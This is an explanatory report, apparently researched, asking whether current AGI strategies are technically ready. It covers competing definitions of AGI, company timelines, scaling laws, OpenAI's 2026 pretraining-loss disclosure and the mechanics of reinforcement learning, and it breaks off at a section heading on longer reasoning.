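# Are current AGI strategies technically ready, or are new paradigms needed?

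## What are the leading AGI programmes building, and what would count as ready?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, unlike programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. The journalist George Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s a small group of researchers pursued the idea when it was unfashionable in their field. It is now the declared goal of some of the best-funded companies in the world. Three lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have much the same goal. Several leaders of these companies expect AGI, or something close to it under another name, before 2030.

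All five companies build on the same recipe, which is the current paradigm. They train a very large neural network on text and other data, improve it by rewarding good answers, let it compute for longer before it answers, and connect it to software that lets it use tools. A new paradigm would be a change in architecture, training objective or way of learning so large that scaling up the recipe would never produce it. The dispute is over whether the recipe is enough to reach AGI by the dates the companies give, or whether some idea is still missing.

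### How a frontier system is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, its weights. Pretraining is the stage that does most to set them. Engineers collect an enormous body of text, code and images, cut it into tokens (for text, words or fragments of words), and make the network assign a probability to every possible next token. Where the true token got too low a probability, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly so as to raise it. Progress shows in the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average error on data that the engineers kept out of training:

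L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

A model that typically assigns a probability of 1/4 to the correct next token has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If that probability rises to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69. The loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as model size, data and computation grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve.

It is less obvious why predicting the next word should produce anything like general ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the task forces a model to learn about the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it will gain broader abilities too. Humans are poor evidence for this, because people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, so the brain must handle language and these other abilities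 separately. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation.

A freshly pretrained model continues documents. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Companies therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers, and then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt by running the code or comparing the final number. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. This produces habits such as planning, checking and starting again. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reward, so the method depends on pretraining having made the model able to solve the problem at least occasionally. The method is also hard to apply to many valuable tasks,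 such as devising a sound legal strategy or finding a promising research question, because they have no quick automatic check.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the same dependence more optimistically. "When we improve the pre-training, it makes all the other steps much easier," he said in an interview that R&D World reported in 2026, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes as it learns by trial and error.

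Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model uses to answer a question. It can go into a long chain of written reasoning or into many separate attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will therefore solve it at least once in twenty tries about 88% of the time. But something has to pick out the right attempt, and more attempts won't help if a systematic error makes the model fail every time.

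The last layer is the scaffold, or harness, which is ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated calls. The model writes a request to run a program or open a file, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Repeating this loop lets the model work through a job as an agent rather than just give an answer. The weights normally stay fixed, so what the agent learns carries over to later sessions only through its notes, unless the company later trains a model on the record of its work.

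Some researchers put more weight on this layer than on the model. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI will come from systems of specialised agents, not from scaling a single model. They reason that when a learner has to cover a space of D dimensions with N examples, its error shrinks only as N^(−1/D). If real tasks fall into K families, each varying along at most d dimensions, with d far below D, then a router that sends every task to the right specialist brings the error to roughly K · N^(−1/d). With ten billion examples, and ignoring other constants, the error is 0.79 for a single learner with D = 100 and 0.1 times K for specialists with d = 10.

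The gap is large, but it depends mostly on the assumptions that the router makes almost no mistakes and that the single model exploits none of the structure the specialists are given. Large networks do find such structure, and in a formula earlier in the same paper, the error of a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) depends on the task's intrinsic dimension. The agents that Liao and colleagues cite as early examples, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are products of the current paradigm, so better orchestration would extend that paradigm rather than replace it.

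### Definitions that give different verdicts

Whether such a system is close to AGI depends heavily on who defines AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's own figures show that AGI has not arrived by that standard. The company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 35% of internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and adds that "humans remain a core part of the AI research loop".

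Brockman uses an easier test. In an interview quoted by R&D World, he said he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come within a couple of years. He meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer but is still "jagged", meaning superhuman at some things and poor at others that people find simple. The charter's "economically valuable work" isn't limited to tasks done at a computer. By September, Musser reports, OpenAI had gone further and said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model GPT-6 Astra.

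In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels that separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Performance runs from "emerging" through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, sets the threshold for AGI at "competent", but defines it as the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is slightly lower than the median *skilled* adult. Genewein and colleagues think current models still fall short because, although superhuman in many respects, they are "not yet general enough".

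*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems against a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. These include reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, and long-term memory storage, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, so these totals don't describe current systems. The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total, because a system could reach 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next. GPT-5 scored close to full marks on general knowledge, writing and mathematics, but zero on storing new long-term memories.

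François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles on which companies now test their models, rejects skill as a measure of intelligence. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given what a system knows at the start and how much experience it has had. By that definition, a high score reached after training on trillions of tokens is little evidence of intelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, likewise told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and learned better from it. On this view, current models are far from AGI, however well they score. The standard is hard to apply because judging efficiency requires knowing what went into training, and companies publish little about that.

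At the other extreme, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They treat generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a system can be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but not very good, like the first large language models. Depending on the definition, judgments of the same technology range from AGI having arrived by 2023 to the view that this approach cannot reach it. A predicted date for AGI is therefore only meaningful if its author states the definition used.

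Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and co-authors argue in a 2026 paper that the concept of AGI should be replaced. LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of the language-model route. According to The Decoder's summary, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* (2026), they argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution specialised it, and people fail to notice because they cannot see their own blind spots. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards. They object that a definition of AGI requiring true generality conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no single algorithm is best across all problems, while a definition limited to human abilities is not general. They propose instead a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and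 they would judge it by how fast it acquires new skills.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had answered earlier versions of this argument before the paper appeared. He said that it confuses general with universal intelligence, and that brains, though not universal, are "extremely general". On the theorem he has the better of it. The no-free-lunch result averages over all possible problems with equal weight, including endless structureless ones that nobody will ever meet. Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid that in the measure of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues use as formal grounding:

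Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here V is the reward that an agent π earns in an environment μ, K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. Simpler environments get more weight, so some agents really are more general than others. But K can't be computed, so Υ can't be measured. Goldfeder and LeCun's complaint that working definitions of AGI are hard to test therefore still holds, even if the charge of incoherence does not. Their own measure, speed of learning, is close to Chollet's.

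### The companies' routes and dates

OpenAI has largely stopped promising AGI by a date and promises an automated AI researcher instead. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman was asked in autumn 2025 when AGI would come. He called the term "hugely overloaded" and said the goal was "by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher". Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to build a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and, by March 2028, what The Decoder described as a fully autonomous researcher able to run independent projects.

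OpenAI says it met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. In the preceding six months, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

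OpenAI has kept the date for the second goal but changed its description. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its staff. The same post lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals, and the September report gives March 2028 as the target for one that works under human supervision. If AI does a third of OpenAI's research in March 2028, with people choosing the questions, the company will have met the June version of the goal but missed the 2025 version.

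Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", roughly meaning a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he saw "a strong chance it could be very soon" if the exponential trend of recent years continues, "which is not certain". Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026) reported this as a likely arrival within one to two years and left out the condition. Amodei was extrapolating from recent progress. Three years earlier, models struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and by January 2026 strong engineers were handing them nearly all their coding.

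Anthropic, like OpenAI, is using its AI to speed up AI development. It states in its stock-market prospectus that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). But Amodei wants to stop short of full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. In an essay of 30 November he called that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and judged that today's AI cannot do it but may be able to in the near future. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the essay and reproduces his announcement that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security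 and alignment.

That delay shows that the dates are partly a matter of choice, so a missed date will not by itself prove that the technology fell short. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in September that slowing down might give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown the same month.

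Forecasts in Google DeepMind's formal documents are more cautious than the founder's. Genewein and colleagues say only that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". They base their outlook on three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for computation per dollar, about 2.5 for hardware spending and about 3 for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They leave open how much this would improve AI's abilities, and consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will "run against its 'natural' limits by the end of the decade".

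Hassabis made a bolder forecast in October 2026, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expects AGI within two to three years, in a profile carried by Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (2026). Earlier in the year he had said three to five. His definition of AGI is among the strictest, requiring the full cognitive range of the human brain. He illustrates it with what Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'* (2026), calls the Einstein Test. As Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes it, an AI that knows only what people knew in 1901 would have to arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Since August, Hassabis has been Alphabet's chief scientist and no longer runs the laboratory day to day. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has also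 acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason to treat his forecast with some care.

Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued in a 22 November essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, that the technology should increase human autonomy. xAI's Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI could be smarter than any single person by the end of that year or in 2027.

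Hassabis is the most open of these leaders about what is missing. According to Tom's Guide, he said in April that researchers must solve problems with continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release), memory, reasoning and consistency before AGI. He did not present these as matters of scale alone, so his short timeline assumes that the solutions come soon. Brockman, by contrast, is betting on one model architecture to handle everything. Amodei's argument depends on the existing trend continuing, and in it he names no particular missing idea.

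OpenAI's plan makes this disagreement harder to settle. Altman and Pachocki believe that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. If that happens, automated researchers built with current methods might discover the paradigm that replaces those methods. LeCun could then be right that language models are not the way to general intelligence, and OpenAI could still be right about its date. The plan would need today's methods to be good enough at research, but not at everything.

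### Grading readiness

One way to judge readiness is NASA's scale of nine technology readiness levels, which runs from level 1, where someone has observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked on actual missions. The levels in between cover proof of concept, laboratory tests of components, tests in a realistic setting, and a prototype in the real operating environment. Using the scale requires designers to distinguish knowing how a technology could work from having shown that it works where they need it.

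A nine-step scale is too fine for AI because the same model may be at different levels for two tasks that look alike. Three grades are enough to show the important distinction.

| Grade | NASA levels, roughly | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in real use | 7–9 | The system does the task in ordinary work, at a known rate of success |
| Shown only in tests | 4–6 | The system does it on a benchmark, in simulation or in a staged trial |
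| Not yet shown | 1–3 | There is an argument, a forecast or a small-scale experiment |

A grade should apply to a capability on a given kind of task, not to a whole model, and should appear with the success rate. For example, the ability of OpenAI's agents to carry out research tasks of two to four hours counts as shown in real use, because the tasks came from researchers at work. In November, OpenAI reported an estimated success rate of 46% for October, up from 23% in March. That average includes 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. OpenAI measured its own agents, and it cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes. The fully autonomous researcher in the original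 2028 goal has not yet been shown.

### What the dates depend on

The companies' timelines depend on seven things. No programme needs all of them equally, and success at the seventh could make up for weakness in some of the others.

1. Continued gains from pretraining. The later stages build on the pretrained model, and Anthropic's plan to start another large run in January shows that the company still expects a return.
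2. Gains outside checkable tasks. Most economically valuable work has no automatic marker, so reinforcement learning must improve judgement and not only mathematics and code.
3. Growing inputs. A tenfold yearly rise in effective compute requires money, chips, electricity and data to keep arriving, along with better algorithms.
4. Learning after deployment. Hassabis lists it as unsolved, and it is the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile.
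5. Transfer to new problems. By Chollet's standard this is what intelligence consists of, and the Einstein Test demands an extreme form of it.
6. Reliability in real work. An agent that succeeds half the time is a useful assistant, but it cannot run a project that depends on fifty steps going right.
7. Faster research. The March 2028 goal and Anthropic's loop both assume that AI will shorten the path to better AI, including to ideas that nobody has had yet.

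## Does more pretraining still produce better models?

Pretraining still produces better models, according to evidence OpenAI published in November 2026. The prediction error of its models fell faster that year than in the three years before. However, this evidence does not show that larger training runs alone are enough. OpenAI credits both research and computing power for the drop, and its models became far more capable between 2023 and 2025 even though their prediction error hardly changed.

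The companies' confidence in pretraining comes from scaling laws. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that faith in these laws' predictive power is largely responsible for this decade's surge of investment in AI.

### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest over 16 billion, and they trained on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. The researchers then fitted this formula to the final losses:

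L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the floor. Even a perfect predictor would make this much error, because text is not fully predictable.
- A/N^a is the extra error due to the network's limited size. A sets how large it is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
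- B/D^b is the extra error due to limited training data, with B and b playing the same roles.

The original constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and limited data adds 0.163. Together they make up the reducible loss of 0.247, which more scale can remove. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens requires a hundred times the compute. The two terms then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the reducible loss falls to 0.124.

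Under the scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, but the total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81. The next hundredfold increase would lower it by another 0.06. Loss keeps falling as compute grows, but each further reduction of the same size requires a much larger increase in compute.

How a company divides its compute between model size and data also matters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model of the example, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a reducible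 loss of 0.30 for Gopher and 0.25 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, averaging 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a DeepMind chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added further error. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these, the hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.069. This reduction of about 0.09 is smaller than the 0.12 given by the published constants, because the new fit treats more of the loss as irreducible.

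DeepMind's practical advice fits the corrected constants better than the old ones. The corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla, whereas the old ones implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held up under various changes to the original analysis.

Both sets of constants come from models of up to about 16 billion parameters, though, so applying them to 700 billion is a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed some curvature at the larger sizes. The constants also depend on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens. We can't infer the floor for computer code, which is much more predictable, from a floor of 1.7 or 1.8 for their mixture of text.

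### Why lower loss does not tell you which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a closing bracket counts as much as a token in the decisive step of a proof. Two models can therefore have the same loss and different strengths. A model can even get better at predicting many kinds of text while getting worse at something people care about. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of a large, mixed text collection, including scientific papers and mathematics problems. Yet it scored lower on four of the 57 exam subjects, among them college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic. Differences of a few points in one subject may be noise, but the formula cannot predict whether such drops will occur.

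Small changes per token also compound over a long answer. A fall of 0.15 in the loss makes a typical stretch of 20 tokens about 20 times more probable, since e^(0.15 × 20) is about 20. For 100 tokens, the factor is over three million. If only an entirely correct long answer earns credit on a test, a model can go from almost never succeeding to succeeding often while its loss falls smoothly. With partial credit, the jump may vanish. This is one source of the dispute that Kearns describes over whether abilities really "emerge" suddenly in larger models or only seem to because of how researchers score them.

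Loss also depends on how confident a model is, so choosing the model with the lower loss can mean choosing the less accurate one. Suppose one model gets eight of ten yes-or-no questions right and puts 99% on every answer it gives, while another gets seven right and puts 70% on each. The more accurate model has a loss of 0.93, mostly because of its two confident mistakes, and the less accurate one has a loss of 0.61. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that, in general, a model that becomes more confident must also become correspondingly more accurate, or it will score worse on this measure.

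Loss is still a useful measure. It falls because models are learning, and models with much lower loss have generally been much better. But the formula predicts only the loss, and people have had to find out after training what a model with that loss could do.

### The plateau of late 2024

Two years before OpenAI's disclosure, much of the industry thought that more pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines from autumn 2024 declaring scaling dead, with companies reportedly seeing too little improvement from ever larger runs. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that pretraining as we know it would end, because computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet to train on.

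GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to show that more pretraining was bringing smaller gains. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed that OpenAI itself thought the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

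A less dramatic explanation is that chips were scarce. To continue the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, and such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving customers. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. On this account, the companies paused the growth of pretraining because they had better uses for their chips, so the pause is weak evidence of what a larger run would have achieved.

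AI progress as a whole did not slow down. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates the faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time companies began training models to reason at length. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on those conditions.

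These measures may be less independent than they look. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a shared measurement artefact could explain why different indices all seem to accelerate in 2024. Even so, the pessimists of late 2024 had good grounds only for their claims about the size of pretraining runs, and those who concluded that AI itself was about to stall were wrong.

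### What OpenAI disclosed in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and Pachocki acknowledges that these help competitors. He measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

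The chart gives the loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity, which is e raised to that power, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, and the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
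| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Next range Pachocki expects | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki believes that this one number largely describes what a model can learn to do, and that later training only brings out those abilities. But he writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear at those values, and he doesn't predict what will come with 0.70. He wants the companies to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that none would cross until it can monitor its models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

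Pachocki points to a steep acceleration in 2026. This trend is based on less than a year of models, so the next one or two models could change it considerably.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks the chart settles the old argument about whether pretraining has plateaued. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), he says that pretraining never stopped improving and merely became boring compared with reasoning models and agents. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points to the flat part of the same chart. He sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a marked improvement only from GPT-5.3 onwards.

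GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat part of the chart. According to Mowshowitz, it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So the large pretraining run of 2025 produced a better predictor, as expected from the scaling law. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because better prediction alone did not make it a better product than smaller models with more training in reasoning and coding.

### How far to trust the curve

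All of these figures come from one company and describe one body of code. A model that has seen more code in training will predict code better, whether or not it has become more intelligent in other ways. Pachocki calls code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for the same reason, because of what they had trained on. Raschka expects some future gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it might well have raised that share in 2026. If it did, part of the steep fall would reflect specialisation. If the snapshot is recent, it probably also contains code that OpenAI's models wrote, and their successors may predict that code unusually well because its style is similar to their own.

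The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, show that different tokenizers produce systematic differences in perplexity. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model would have the same total loss, but about 0.96 per token. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It could not produce the steep fall of 2026 if the recent models all share one tokenizer.

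The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and compute, suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set makes each point on the curve less certain, but it would not obviously make successive models all appear to improve, unless the later ones had been trained on material very like the test.

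Microsoft has run a partial outside check. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, put that in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. Another company's model got a sensible score, which is evidence that the scores don't reflect only some quirk of OpenAI's training, but a single model cannot confirm a trend over time. Suleyman also suggested that laboratories with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which measures error against the length of the original text and so makes their scores comparable.

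Better prediction through pretraining has thus been shown only in tests. The weaker part of Pachocki's argument is the inference from better prediction to real abilities. The best evidence against it is the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when the loss hardly moved but the score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale roughly doubled. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for much of that gain, and OpenAI accepts that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises ability without lowering perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress of those years.

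Pachocki dates the breakthrough in mathematics to the switch to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz does not dispute the timing, but points out that everything else about the models was improving too, so the lower loss may not have been the cause. A cleaner test would compare what two base models with different losses could do after identical later training.

### What the unknown floor hides

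Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.76 can be removed. Some of it is unpredictable, such as which of two equally good names a programmer gave a variable. OpenAI says it does not know how large this unpredictable part is. It expects the curve to flatten as models approach that floor, with each small gain then representing a larger leap in intelligence.

The chart's meaning depends heavily on the floor. The table below takes the rate from Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, in which a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, and applies it to OpenAI's figures under four possible floors. "Effective compute" here means actual compute multiplied by any gain in the efficiency of the methods.

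| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4 to the 0.76 model | Effective compute needed for that fall | Further effective compute to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 7 times | 3 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 21 times | 8 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.16 | 81 times | 46 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.11 | 300 times | 830 times |

The rate may differ for OpenAI's code and methods, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how little we can infer about dates from the chart. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in about six months with a floor of 0.30, and in almost three years with a floor of 0.65. A straight line through the 2026 points does not include a floor, so it will be too optimistic if the floor is close.

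### Larger runs or better methods?

The cause of a drop in loss matters for the companies' timelines. A company can lower the loss by using more compute or by finding a method that gets more from the same compute, and either can produce the same loss. Chinchilla beat Gopher without more compute because its designers had found a better balance between model size and training data.

Researchers therefore try to measure the contribution of methods separately. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to estimate how much the parameters and tokens needed for a given loss have shrunk over time. A new method that halves both reaches the same loss with a quarter of the compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines progress more broadly, as reaching the same capabilities with less compute, and includes improvements in data and training technique.

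Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving differ widely. Genewein and colleagues assume that methods become about three times more efficient each year, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times. The paper tracks how the compute needed by the most efficient models at each level of capability fell over time. This measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing level, which is easier than reaching a new one because followers know it is possible and may be able to learn from the leaders' outputs. The paper also combines the results for different levels using subjective weights. Its estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the frontier will advance.

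In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the curve's steep fall in 2026 mostly to "long term research and compute investments", and in smaller part to automation. OpenAI has not said how much each factor contributed, and Pachocki does not say what the research consisted of. If it made ordinary next-token training more efficient, the current paradigm can improve further than its critics expected in 2024. The fall would instead support the view that new ideas are necessary if the research fundamentally changed the architecture or the training objective. In either case, the curve does not show that making the same kind of model larger would have been enough to produce the fall.

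The flat years are just as ambiguous, because OpenAI may have been reaching GPT-4's loss with much smaller and cheaper models. A chart of loss against date cannot show that progress. Raschka would like to see the same models' loss plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on one curve with GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger runs would explain most of the acceleration, and whether it continued would depend mainly on money, chips and data. If they lay far below that curve, better methods would explain most of the gain, and OpenAI would have to keep finding new ones to sustain the pace.

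## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add, and at what cost?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and longer reasoning account for much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a period when pretraining loss hardly moved. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. It can also enable a model to solve new problems, but usually only those just beyond its current ability, and often with outside help. Both methods get expensive at the frontier, and they work best where a program can check the answer.

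### How a model learns from its own attempts

In each round of training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, typically 8 or 16, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program scores each solution 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the tokens in those that scored below it less likely.

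In a widely used version called GRPO, each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a successful solution as much as the decisive step.

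If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it could learn the most from. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success.

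### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

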